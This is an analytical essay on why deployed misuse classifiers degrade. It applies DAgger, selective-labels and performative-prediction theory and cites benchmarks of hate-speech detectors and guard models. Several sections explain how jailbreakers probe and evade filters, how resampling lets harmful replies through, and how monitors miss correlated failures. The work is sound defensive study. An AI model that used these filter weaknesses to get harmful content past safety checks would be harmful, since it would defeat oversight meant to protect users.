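The result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and its class of policies to contain the expert's policy. Recent work on language models suggests that the second condition, called realizability, matters a great deal. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) ensured realizability by training a small model with reinforcement learning to create the expert, then training the original model to imitate it on arithmetic puzzles and maths problems. Training on the expert's written answers was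 enough to match the expert. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the expert scores them token by token, was no more accurate and no faster.

When Zhang and colleagues instead used demonstrations from outside the student's model family, students trained on written answers performed well below the expert. They prove that offline imitation can fail under this kind of mismatch even when *T* = 1, because the expert may rarely give the answers that a limited student could learn. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports consistent results for tasks in which the learner can't observe the full state. In those tasks, behaviour cloning's error grew strongly with the horizon and DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert, so the mismatch may be a more basic cause of the growth than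 a shortage of data.

An unreliable expert is another reason to train interactively. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action at each step is replaced by noise with probability η, while the learner aims to match the expert without the noise. A learner that only has recordings needs a number of trajectories that grows like (1 − η)^−*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. With 5% noise and 100 steps, only about 1 recorded trajectory in 170 is free of noise. If the learner acts and the noisy expert only labels its states, the noise spoils some labels but doesn't push the trajectory off course, and the number needed grows only with the square of *T*. This proof assumes that the learner knows how the noise works, though the paper relaxes this assumption for an expert that is otherwise deterministic.

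Human labellers make mistakes, as noisy experts do, but they usually read finished transcripts, where a wrong label doesn't change any later turns. Their mistakes are then ordinary label noise, without the exponential penalty. The penalty would become relevant if the training data came from moderators who had intervened in live conversations, because their mistakes would have changed the later turns.

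### DAgger for language-model agents

Software agents are more like the kart than a model giving a single maths answer is, because they act over dozens of turns and each command changes what they see next. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher supplied the label at every turn, including those where the student acted. The figures below are the shares of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from GitHub.

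| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Teacher's trajectories only | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads the next best method by 17 or 18 tasks out of 466, so the exact margin is uncertain, but the methods rank in the same order for both students. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying the teacher, whichever method was used.

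Li and colleagues also measured the shift directly, by letting the 4B student act and calculating how far its choices diverged from the teacher's in the situations it reached. When the student trained only on the teacher's trajectories, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Pure on-policy distillation started slowly because a weak student reaches hopeless situations, where the teacher's advice isn't much use.

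Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, used a simpler scheme. The student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it. They kept only successful runs and trained only on the expert's part. In relative terms, a 7-billion-parameter student solved 14% more tasks than with ordinary imitation, and a 32-billion-parameter student solved 13% more. The scheme gives up DAgger's guarantee, because the student didn't reach the states in the expert's later turns by itself.

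They also found that training the student on its own trajectories, even the successful ones, could make the student much worse. DAgger takes its states from the learner and its labels from the expert. A company that retrains a misuse classifier on the classifier's own verdicts has on-policy text, but it lacks the expert labels that correct the learner's mistakes in DAgger.

In both studies the expert was a larger or stronger model than the student, so these gains could come from the length of the tasks, the student's limits, or both.

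### What carries over to a misuse classifier

Translating the theory into moderation is easy on paper.

| Imitation learning | Moderation |
|---|---|
| Expert | Human labeller |
| Learner | Misuse classifier |
| State | The exchange the classifier reads |
| Action | Its verdict, to flag or to pass |
| Horizon *T* | The number of verdicts in a conversation |
| What produces the next state | The generator and the user |

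Whether the theorems matter depends on whether the classifier's verdicts affect the exchanges it sees next. In shadow deployment they don't, so each wrong verdict adds exactly one error and errors don't compound. With a 1% error rate on the target text, the expected number of errors over 100 exchanges is 1.

A classifier that passively scores a fixed generator's outputs still faces ordinary covariate shift, but correcting it doesn't require DAgger. Every round would draw from the same distribution, so a single random sample of labelled target text, as large as all the rounds combined, would work just as well.

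If a flag ends the conversation and users don't otherwise react to the classifier, it changes nothing before its first flag. Every exchange it processes is therefore one the generator would have produced without it, so logs of unguarded conversations cover every state it can be given. But the harm from its errors can still grow quadratically with conversation length. If a harmless conversation would have lasted 100 turns and each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the user loses about 37 turns on average. In a 10-turn conversation with a 0.1% chance per turn, the expected loss is about 0.05 turns, so this is mainly a problem for long sessions, such as those of coding agents.

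DAgger can't remove the loss from mistakenly ending a conversation. Nothing can repair the mistake afterward, so *u* is as large as the number of turns left, and the bound returns to *T*²ε. The operator has to lower the error rate or use a milder intervention, such as withholding one reply and letting the user continue.

Milder interventions cause their own problem by creating text that the unguarded system would never have produced. For example, the user whose question about a jammed lock was blocked rewords it and sends it again. If a flag reroutes the conversation to a stricter model, the later turns contain that model's writing. A classifier trained only on unguarded conversations hasn't seen these exchanges, just as a driving model trained only on good driving hasn't seen the edge of the road.

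Resampling, in which the generator tries again whenever the classifier flags a reply, can turn small error rates into large ones. Suppose that every attempt is harmful and the classifier misses 10% of harmful replies. If the misses are independent, the chance that a harmful reply gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Misuse classifiers can have a problem similar to Mario's trouble with obstacles. If human moderators stepped in at the first harmful turn of each conversation in a company's training transcripts, the transcripts contain no examples of the turns that follow a missed one. The classifier has to classify those turns whenever it misses the first harmful turn itself. Transcripts of conversations that ran to the end without moderation don't have this gap.

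The classifier can also shape its future training data without changing any conversations. If reviewers label only the exchanges it flags, the next training set contains its false alarms but none of its misses. DAgger avoids this because the expert labels every state the learner visits, including those the learner would not have flagged.

Foster and colleagues' result covers offline imitation learning, where "offline" means that the expert acted in the same environment the learner will face. For a misuse classifier, that means labelled conversations with the same generator and the same kind of users. The theorem does not cover scripted examples or transcripts from a different generator, so it does not show that old transcripts are generally good enough.

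Realizability is doubtful too, since a small guard model probably can't reproduce every judgement of a trained reviewer. The one-step theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't transfer directly, because it concerns a choice among countless possible answers, while a classifier has only two. Shimodaira's older result on importance weighting gives a simpler reason to prefer target text. If a model can't be right on every input, it should be fitted to the inputs it will receive.

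### What DAgger assumes and moderation lacks

DAgger needs an expert who can label every state the learner visits. The kart driver needed about 20,000 labels over 20 rounds, which one person can supply with a joystick. The Mario player needed 100,000, but a program produced them. A popular chat service generates far more exchanges than people can read. *LiSA* (2026) describes many deployed guardrails as largely fixed after release, with sparse failures and only occasional user reports as feedback. Users mostly report errors that annoy them, and someone who has obtained harmful instructions has no reason to report the failure.

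A language model can label much more text than people can, as in the experiments on coding agents. But DAgger treats the expert's labels as correct, so the classifier also learns the language model's mistakes. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises this objection to using classic DAgger for language-model agents, and adds that DAgger was designed for problems in which an expert can judge each state locally. In moderation, a question about a chemical may be harmless or the first step of a plan, and even an excellent reviewer can't always tell which from the conversation so far.

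Harmful states must also be common enough to learn from. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a dataset of 20,000 labels, the size of the kart driver's, would include about two harmful exchanges. DAgger's guarantee, like the bound on target error, concerns the average error, so a classifier that never flags anything could meet it.

Counting all errors equally causes another problem, which Ross and Bagnell illustrate with a road beside a cliff in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014). A learner that drives off the cliff can easily score well afterwards, because the expert would also just go straight from then on. Similarly, a misuse classifier that ended a harmless conversation at the first turn would make one error, while one that let it continue but wrongly withheld two replies would make two, although most users would prefer the second classifier.

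Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains the learner to minimise the cost that would follow from each action if the expert took over afterwards. This would distinguish withholding one reply from losing the whole conversation. The method can fail when the expert is much better than the learner. For example, a skilled driver can take a short road along a cliff, but a learner who copies that choice may drive off the edge. Similarly, a human reviewer might let an ambiguous opening pass, confident of recognising harm later, but a small classifier that learned to do the same might miss that harm.

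Finally, DAgger assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the policy. The online learning part of the argument is robust to an adversary, because no-regret algorithms allow an opponent to choose the losses in each round. But low regret only means doing about as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, and if attackers invent new jailbreaks in every round, even that policy may do badly.

The guarantee about deployment is even weaker, because it requires the same policy to lead to the same states after training as during it. A kart track meets this condition, but jailbreakers don't, since they can probe the finished classifier for as long as they like and concentrate on whatever it misses. The classifier's error rate on exchanges from the last training round then no longer matches its error rate on the exchanges it receives in deployment. The theory of performative prediction deals directly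 with this problem.

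## How blocking, missing labels and adaptation feed back into a classifier

A deployed misuse classifier changes its own data in three ways. It removes the text it flags, its flags often determine which texts reviewers label, and the people it blocks change what they write. The first two cause problems even when nobody reacts to the classifier.

### What gets past a filter

Suppose that a jailbreak prompt makes a generator's replies harmful 90% of the time. The classifier misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so a single reply has these chances:

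| | Passes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Harmless | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The user receives a harmful reply 4.5% of the time if a flag ends the exchange, and about 31% of the time if the generator retries until a reply passes.

To derive this, let *h* be the share of replies that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. One attempt delivers a harmful reply with probability *hm*, and it delivers a reply of either kind with probability

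*s* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

A harmful reply arrives on attempt *k* if the classifier flags all *k* − 1 earlier attempts, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1), and then misses. Adding up the possibilities gives a geometric series:

P(harm delivered) = *hm* + (1 − *s*)*hm* + (1 − *s*)²*hm* + … = *hm* / *s*

In the example, this is 0.045 / 0.144, or 31.25%, after an average of 1/*s* (about seven) attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for a model that redraws maths answers until a checker accepts one.

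A real system would limit the number of attempts. If the limit is *N*, a formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) multiplies the result by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*.

| Attempts allowed | User receives some reply | User receives a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 31.3% |

In every row, about 31% of the replies that reach the user are harmful. Resampling doesn't change that share, but it replaces refusals with more replies, some of them harmful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts can't reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong, however much computing power is available.

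Resampling adds almost no risk on ordinary traffic. If a prompt produces harmful replies only 1% of the time, a harmful reply reaches the user 0.050% of the time when the system ends the exchange after a block, and 0.051% of the time when it resamples. On the kind of prompt that jailbreakers look for, however, resampling multiplies the risk by seven.

*Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists this method as the most common way to handle a reply that a detector flags as unsafe. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers ran every reply in a user study through OpenAI's moderation classifier and regenerated any flagged reply until one passed. Their paid participants had little reason to seek harmful text, so the extra risk was probably tiny.

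An advantage of resampling is that the operator can set a much stricter threshold, because a false alarm uses only computing time. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) filtered a story generator so that its continuations wouldn't injure any characters. Their final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations and wrongly rejected about 25% of harmless ones, with little effect on the quality of the stories. At those rates, unlimited resampling on the 90% prompt would return a harmful output about 1% of the time. But the rates were measured on ordinary stories, and contractors with an editing tool still found text that fooled the classifier every 26 minutes on average.

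The formula assumes that the classifier's misses are independent across attempts. Suppose instead that it misses every harmful reply on 5% of such prompts and none on the others. Both policies then deliver a harmful reply about 4.5% of the time on average, because another attempt rarely changes the outcome. This average is not very reassuring, since anyone who finds one of the prompts where the classifier fails can use it repeatedly.

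Resampling also changes the classifier's inputs. The 90% prompt leads to seven attempts for every one from an ordinary prompt, so difficult prompts make up a larger share of those inputs than of users' requests. This probably explains why Ziegler and colleagues' classifiers rejected about 25% of random story snippets but 50–60% of the continuations proposed during resampling.

### Why rescoring delivered text finds nothing

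An operator cannot reliably measure the remaining harm by running the classifier over the replies that users received. Those replies were delivered because they scored below the threshold, and they will score below it again unless the classifier's scores vary randomly. The classifier would therefore flag none of them, even if 31% were harmful replies that it had missed the first time.

Running a judge model several times, or running several judges, helps only if the verdicts are wrong in different cases. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of maths problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) similarly found that combining safety monitors caught few of the harmful requests that a single monitor missed.

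Comparing an old classifier with its replacement on delivered traffic is also misleading, because that traffic contains only the harmful replies the old classifier missed. Suppose the old classifier catches 95% of harmful replies and the new one catches 50%, with independent mistakes. On delivered traffic, the new classifier catches half of the harmful replies and the old one catches none, so an operator relying on this test would replace a good classifier with a bad one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that evaluation data come from the same decision system people want to improve.

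A fair comparison needs labeled replies, both those the old classifier blocked and those it passed. Blocked replies are easy to keep, but labels for the passed ones are much harder to get.

### Labels that exist only for flagged text

In the earlier example, a service has 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. If reviewers read only flagged exchanges, they label 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 false alarms, but never see the five harmful ones that the classifier missed.

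Retraining on these labels teaches the classifier to stop flagging text like the false alarms, but not to start flagging text like the misses. If engineers add unreviewed traffic to the training set as harmless examples, they mislabel the misses. New misses can also build up. For example, correcting false alarms about chemistry homework might make the classifier overlook a few real requests about chemical weapons. Reviewers would no longer see those requests, so later rounds of review couldn't reverse the mistake.

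Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), is a judge's bail decision. Researchers can observe whether defendants return to court only if the judge released them, so the labelled cases aren't a random sample of all defendants. In moderation the selection is reversed, because labels exist for the texts the classifier blocked instead of the ones it let through.

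Labels from flagged text alone barely constrain estimates of recall. In the example, nobody has labelled the 998,905 exchanges that passed. Recall would be 100% if all of them were harmless and about 0.01% if all of them were harmful. The lower figure is implausible only because of what we already know about users.

Texts that pass never get a label, so reweighting can't make up for the missing labeled examples, just as it can't make up for kinds of text that a source never produces. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the decision-maker used no hidden information.

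*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of a label doesn't depend on what the label would be. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. Flag-only review can meet the first condition, because the classifier's score depends only on the text, but it violates overlap, because unflagged outputs never get a label.

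Without overlap, someone has to assume that a pattern in the labelled cases continues into the unlabelled ones.

Retraining can go badly wrong even if users never change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a one-parameter model and two groups of people, all of whom have a positive label. The model must give the groups opposite scores, and the larger group (90% of the people) gets the negative score whenever the parameter is above zero. With every label available, the best allowed parameter is therefore zero. But a model with a positive parameter gets labels only from the smaller group. A higher parameter always fits those labels better, so retraining pushes it to the maximum allowed value.

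Valdrighi and colleagues train against the worst plausible labels for the unlabelled cases. This assumes that similar cases have similar chances of a positive label, so labelled cases limit which labels are plausible for similar unlabelled ones. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training with every label, while reusing data from earlier models was no better than training on accepted applicants alone. The method requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of a positive label can change between similar cases, which labels from one side of a fixed threshold can't provide. In one experiment, they estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

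### Apple tasting and random review

In related theoretical work, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that judges items one at a time and finds out the correct answer only when it accepts an item. In a version of the apple example from *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015), a grower tastes each apple before discarding it and so learns whether it was bad, but learns nothing about the apples that go to market. Similarly, a classifier whose flags go to reviewers gets their labels only for the outputs it flags.

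The theory is encouraging, as long as the learner sometimes checks items that look fine. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places the problem in the "easy" class, where the best achievable regret, counted in mistakes, grows like √*T* over *T* items. Average regret per item therefore shrinks towards zero, as it does with full feedback.

Like DAgger's guarantee, this one is weak when harm is rare. If 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier could miss all 100 and still stay within a regret bound on the order of √*T*, which is 1,000 here.

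The learner doesn't have to explore at random, but it can't rely on its initial judgment of a whole category of items forever. Nearly all the early algorithms explored at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) presents a widely applicable deterministic algorithm for cases where some rule in the learner's class makes no mistakes.

Moderation has an advantage over apple tasting because a reviewer can label a reply without blocking it. Checking a reply the classifier let through takes reviewers' time and reduces users' privacy, but it doesn't cause a false alarm.

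Reviewers need to label some of the text that a classifier passes, because flagged text alone doesn't show how much harmful text it misses. Two services can have identical flagged texts even if no harmful text passes on one, while users of the other regularly get harmful replies in code words that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Random selection makes those labels easy to interpret. If reviewers check each passed reply with probability *r* and judge correctly, the number of harmful replies they find, divided by *r*, is an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful replies that passed. Reviewers can check suspicious replies more often, as long as every passed reply has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight each result by the inverse of that chance. The user simulator study used a similar method to check for personal information, with manual review of every query that an automated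 scan had flagged and a random sample of the rest.

When harm is rare, random review requires checking many exchanges to find each miss. In the example, checking a random 1% of the passed exchanges would find, on average, 0.05 misses out of the five.

### When people respond to the classifier

So far we have assumed that the users and the generator stay the same. In practice, people reword blocked requests, share prompts that work and give up on those that don't, and developers may adapt the generator. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) proposes fine-tuning the generator to avoid replies near the classifier's threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

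*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of models that change the data they predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

Let θ be a model's parameters and *D*(θ) the data that appear once the model is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on *D*(θ). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(θ), so retraining on *D*(θ) gives the same model back.

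The stable and optimal forecasts can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The chance of heads is ½ + 0.2*x* + 0.2θ*x*, where *x* is a known feature equal to 1 or −1 and 0.2 is an illustrative value. The forecast is ½ + θ*x*. The stable θ is 0.25, which forecasts the chance of heads exactly. The optimal θ is about 0.33. Its forecast is slightly wrong about the chance of heads, but it makes the coin more biased and the result therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

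A misuse classifier is stable when retraining wouldn't change it, though it may not be the best one to deploy. A different classifier might do better by discouraging people from attempting misuse, but an engineer who only retrains on recent traffic has no way to discover this.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The theorem uses three quantities:

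- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum steepness of the bowl formed by the loss as the parameters vary.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

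If two models' parameters differ by Δ, their data differ by at most εΔ, so the slopes of their loss functions differ by at most βεΔ at any point. When the loss functions have curvature of at least γ, this difference separates their minimums by at most βεΔ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the gap shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds.

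A one-parameter model shows both outcomes. Let θ be the classifier's estimate of how indirectly people word the typical harmful request, on a scale where 0 is ordinary wording. Suppose that people word their requests more indirectly as the classifier learns to expect it, so that the true average is 1 + *e*θ. Retraining with squared loss sets the new θ to the average of the latest data:

new θ = 1 + *e* × old θ

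Here γ/β is 1 and the sensitivity is *e*. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives these values:

| Round | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With *e* = 0.5, θ settles at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and its distance from that point halves every round. With *e* = 1.2, the stable point is −5, but each round multiplies θ's distance from it by 1.2, so θ diverges.

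People may also return to blunt wording once the classifier expects indirect wording. With *e* = −1.2, retraining on only the latest data makes the estimates alternate between too high and too low, and the swings grow. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, fixes this case. The estimates start at 1, 0.4 and 0.44 and approach the stable point at about 0.45. Keeping old data dampens the swings, but it doesn't fix the runaway case of *e* = 1.2.

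Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when θ reaches ½, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable point exists. Something similar could happen if jailbreakers have two prompt styles and all switch to whichever one the latest classifier catches less well.

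When the conditions hold and the loss changes by at most *L* per unit of movement in the data, the stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart. Retraining therefore gets close to the best model when people respond only weakly.

### Strategic users and determined attackers

Performative prediction doesn't explain why the data change. In strategic classification, they change because people want a particular verdict and will spend money or effort to get it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then spends resources to change the features it reads. The first player tries to choose a classifier that will still be accurate after the second has responded.

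Suppose that harmful requests score at least 7 on a ten-point suspicion scale. Their senders gain 2 units of benefit from getting past the classifier and lose 1 unit for each point they take off the score by disguising a request, so they will take off up to 2 points. A threshold of 7 therefore lets through every harmful request that originally scored below 9. A threshold of 5 blocks all harmful requests, but harmless users whose requests score between 5 and 7 must reword them or accept a block.

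Perdomo and colleagues point out that the best classifier in this game is the performatively optimal one. Their theorem therefore gives conditions under which ordinary retraining works even when users are strategic. Retraining finds a stable classifier close to the optimal one, as long as disguise is difficult enough to keep the sensitivity low.

Finding the optimal classifier directly is harder, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it is computationally intractable for strategic classification in general.

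Adversarial classification, the title of a 2004 paper by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, concerns opponents who want the classifier to fail. Spam is a typical case, and *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Brückner and Scheffer (2011) with one of the first models of it, in which the filter moves first and the spammer responds. Chat services face jailbreakers, who want the classifier to reach the wrong verdict, but also users who reword an innocent question, such as one about a jammed lock, so that it reaches the right one.

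The effort needed to disguise a harmful request matters most. If it falls from 1 to 0.2 per point in the example, a request can move ten points, the whole scale, and no threshold is useful. Jailbreaks can become this easy because one person may spend weeks finding a prompt that thousands of others then copy in seconds.

Good performance on past attacks isn't enough either. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) compares two standards for judging a learner. The first is the fixed classifier that would have done best on the data that actually arrived, which is the standard in DAgger's guarantee. The second is the fixed classifier that would have done best if people had responded to it instead. The paper proves that a learner can do nearly as well as the first and still fall far behind the second, or the other way round.

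### Which assumptions fail

Like DAgger's guarantee, the convergence theorem requires strong convexity, so it applies better to a linear probe than to a guard model. Retraining the same guard model from different random seeds can give different parameters, so the retrained model isn't uniquely defined.

Measuring how sensitive the data is to a classifier's parameters is also awkward, because two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores, and users respond to a classifier's behavior rather than its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions. It also weakens the convexity requirement, so it comes closer to fitting guard models.

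But users of a chat service usually see only whether a reply was blocked. Suppose that 10,000 people use the same jailbreak template, which scores 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80. A small update that raises the template's score to 0.81 blocks all of them at once, and many may switch to a new method. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that thresholds can break the sensitivity condition in this way, and that few researchers have studied the problem.

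This theory and DAgger's guarantee both assume that an unchanged model keeps producing the same data, an assumption that determined attackers also break. Some later theories let the data depend on earlier conditions as well as the current model, which suits gradual adaptation. Applying them would still require specifying how people respond, which is impossible for a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet.

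Retraining may still work without a guarantee of convergence. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg et al., 2026) states only that convergence is no longer certain when an assumption fails. A company may do well by retraining often, especially if it notices new attacks faster than they spread.

When labels are missing, convergence can be a bad sign. If a classifier flags nothing, users have no reason to adapt. If reviewers also see only flagged text, they produce no labels that could change the classifier, so it stays the same through every round of retraining, with a recall of zero.

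## Tests of the same classifier on text from different sources

There are theoretical reasons to expect a classifier to make more errors when the text changes, but they aren't enough to predict how many more. The simplest way to find out is to test a finished classifier, unchanged, on text from several sources. Lin and colleagues did this in 2023 with older toxicity detectors and chatbot prompts. Since then, researchers have compared text from different generators, attacks and writing styles, and have replaced the generator while keeping the probe that reads its activations fixed.

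### Hate speech from six generators

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, on text from six generators. The researchers asked each generator to say something about each of 34 identity groups, such as immigrants or Muslims. Half of the prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. They sent each prompt on its own and inside two jailbreak prompts. After discarding 3,178 refusals, they had 7,838 samples, of which human labellers judged 3,641 to be hateful.

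The F1 scores below range from 0 to 1 and are macro-averaged, so each is the average of separate F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful text.

| Text from | Perspective | OpenAI's tool | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
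| People | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.742 |

Shen and colleagues concluded that detectors are less effective on text from newer models, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is large for two of these three detectors. But on GPT-4's text, Perspective started flagging harmless samples rather than missing more hate speech. About 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective seems to treat swearing as a sign of hate.

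| Perspective's results | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful samples | 1,079 | 321 |
| Non-hateful samples | 422 | 726 |
| False positive rate | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| Recall, calculated from the F1 score | about 94% | about 98% |

Perspective's recall was slightly higher on GPT-4 text. An operator who kept using Perspective after switching to GPT-4 would have blocked far more harmless text, but would not have let more hate speech through.

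F1 also exaggerates the change because about 72% of the GPT-3.5 samples are hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 samples. Perspective's F1 on the GPT-4 samples was 0.62. With the same error rates, it would have been about 0.75 if the share of hateful samples had matched the GPT-3.5 set.

The evidence that newer models' outputs are harder to classify also comes mostly from this one pair. OPT is the oldest of the six generators, yet Perspective and OpenAI's tool had their second-lowest model scores on it. All three detectors in the table did at least slightly better on Vicuna than on GPT-3.5, which came out earlier. Unclear labels may explain some of the low scores on OPT, since the human labellers' agreement on its samples was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on GPT-4's samples was 0.96, so unclear labels don't explain the low scores on GPT-4.

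A simple theory of distribution shift does not easily explain the results for human text. The open detectors were trained largely on human posts, yet six of the eight detectors had their lowest score on human-written samples from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. One possible reason is that the human text was more varied, since the generators all answered the same six short prompts while the people chose their own topics. The human samples also come from an older dataset with its own labellers, who may have applied a different standard.

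### When newer generators produce no hate speech

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine generators. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful samples. Both jailbreak prompts had stopped working on GPT-4, and one had stopped working on GPT-3.5, whose hateful samples fell from 1,079 to 455. Mistral-Instruct produced the most hateful samples, 1,253.

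The dataset contains no hate speech from the three models, so researchers cannot use it to measure recall, the share of their hate speech that a detector catches. Their harmless samples can only reveal false alarms. Becker and colleagues nevertheless write that performance on GPT-4 and GPT-5 is still significantly worse than on GPT-3.5. They have evidence for GPT-4 from the original samples, but the new samples could support at most a claim about false alarms for GPT-5-nano.

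The missing hate speech doesn't show that detectors have become unnecessary either. Two old jailbreaks stopped working on these models, as one would expect after developers had years to block them. A detector guarding GPT-5-nano has to catch the output of jailbreaks that still work, and neither dataset contains any such output.

Becker and colleagues reproduced the drop on the original GPT-4 samples. When they reran Perspective, its F1 for the hateful class alone was 0.933 on GPT-3.5 and 0.613 on GPT-4, almost exactly what the error rates in the table above imply. These F1 scores can't be compared directly with the macro-averaged ones. The researchers also confirmed that detectors do worse on human text, where none scored above 0.67.

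Their new dataset is less reliable because GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all of it. On the original samples, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, and most of its mistakes were labelling harmless text as hateful. OpenAI's newest moderation model had the best F1 on the new dataset, 0.891. Becker and colleagues suspect that it scored best partly because the labels came from another OpenAI model, and two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes.

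### Guard models on ten generators

Guard models also perform very differently on replies from different generators. Liu and colleagues, whose results for the original Llama Guard appeared earlier, tested nine guards on replies from ten generators under jailbreak attack. They measured F1 and expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a guard is 95% confident on a group of replies but right on about 70% of them, the gap for that group is about 25 points.

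| Guard | Trained on replies from | F1 on Llama 2 | F1 on the other nine | Calibration error on Llama 2 | Calibration error on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama checkpoints | 44 | 54–75 | 11% | 23–49% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31 | 60–89 | 41% | 22–36% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | several models | 80 | 84–100 | 13% | 3–30% |
| WildGuard | several models | 80 | 82–95 | 17% | 9–37% |

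Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies generalise poorly to other models, and that training on several models helps. If so, Llama Guard should do well on Llama 2's replies, because its training replies came from Llama checkpoints, but its F1 was lowest there. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't refute it either, since those checkpoints were internal to Meta and their replies may have differed from those of the released Llama 2.

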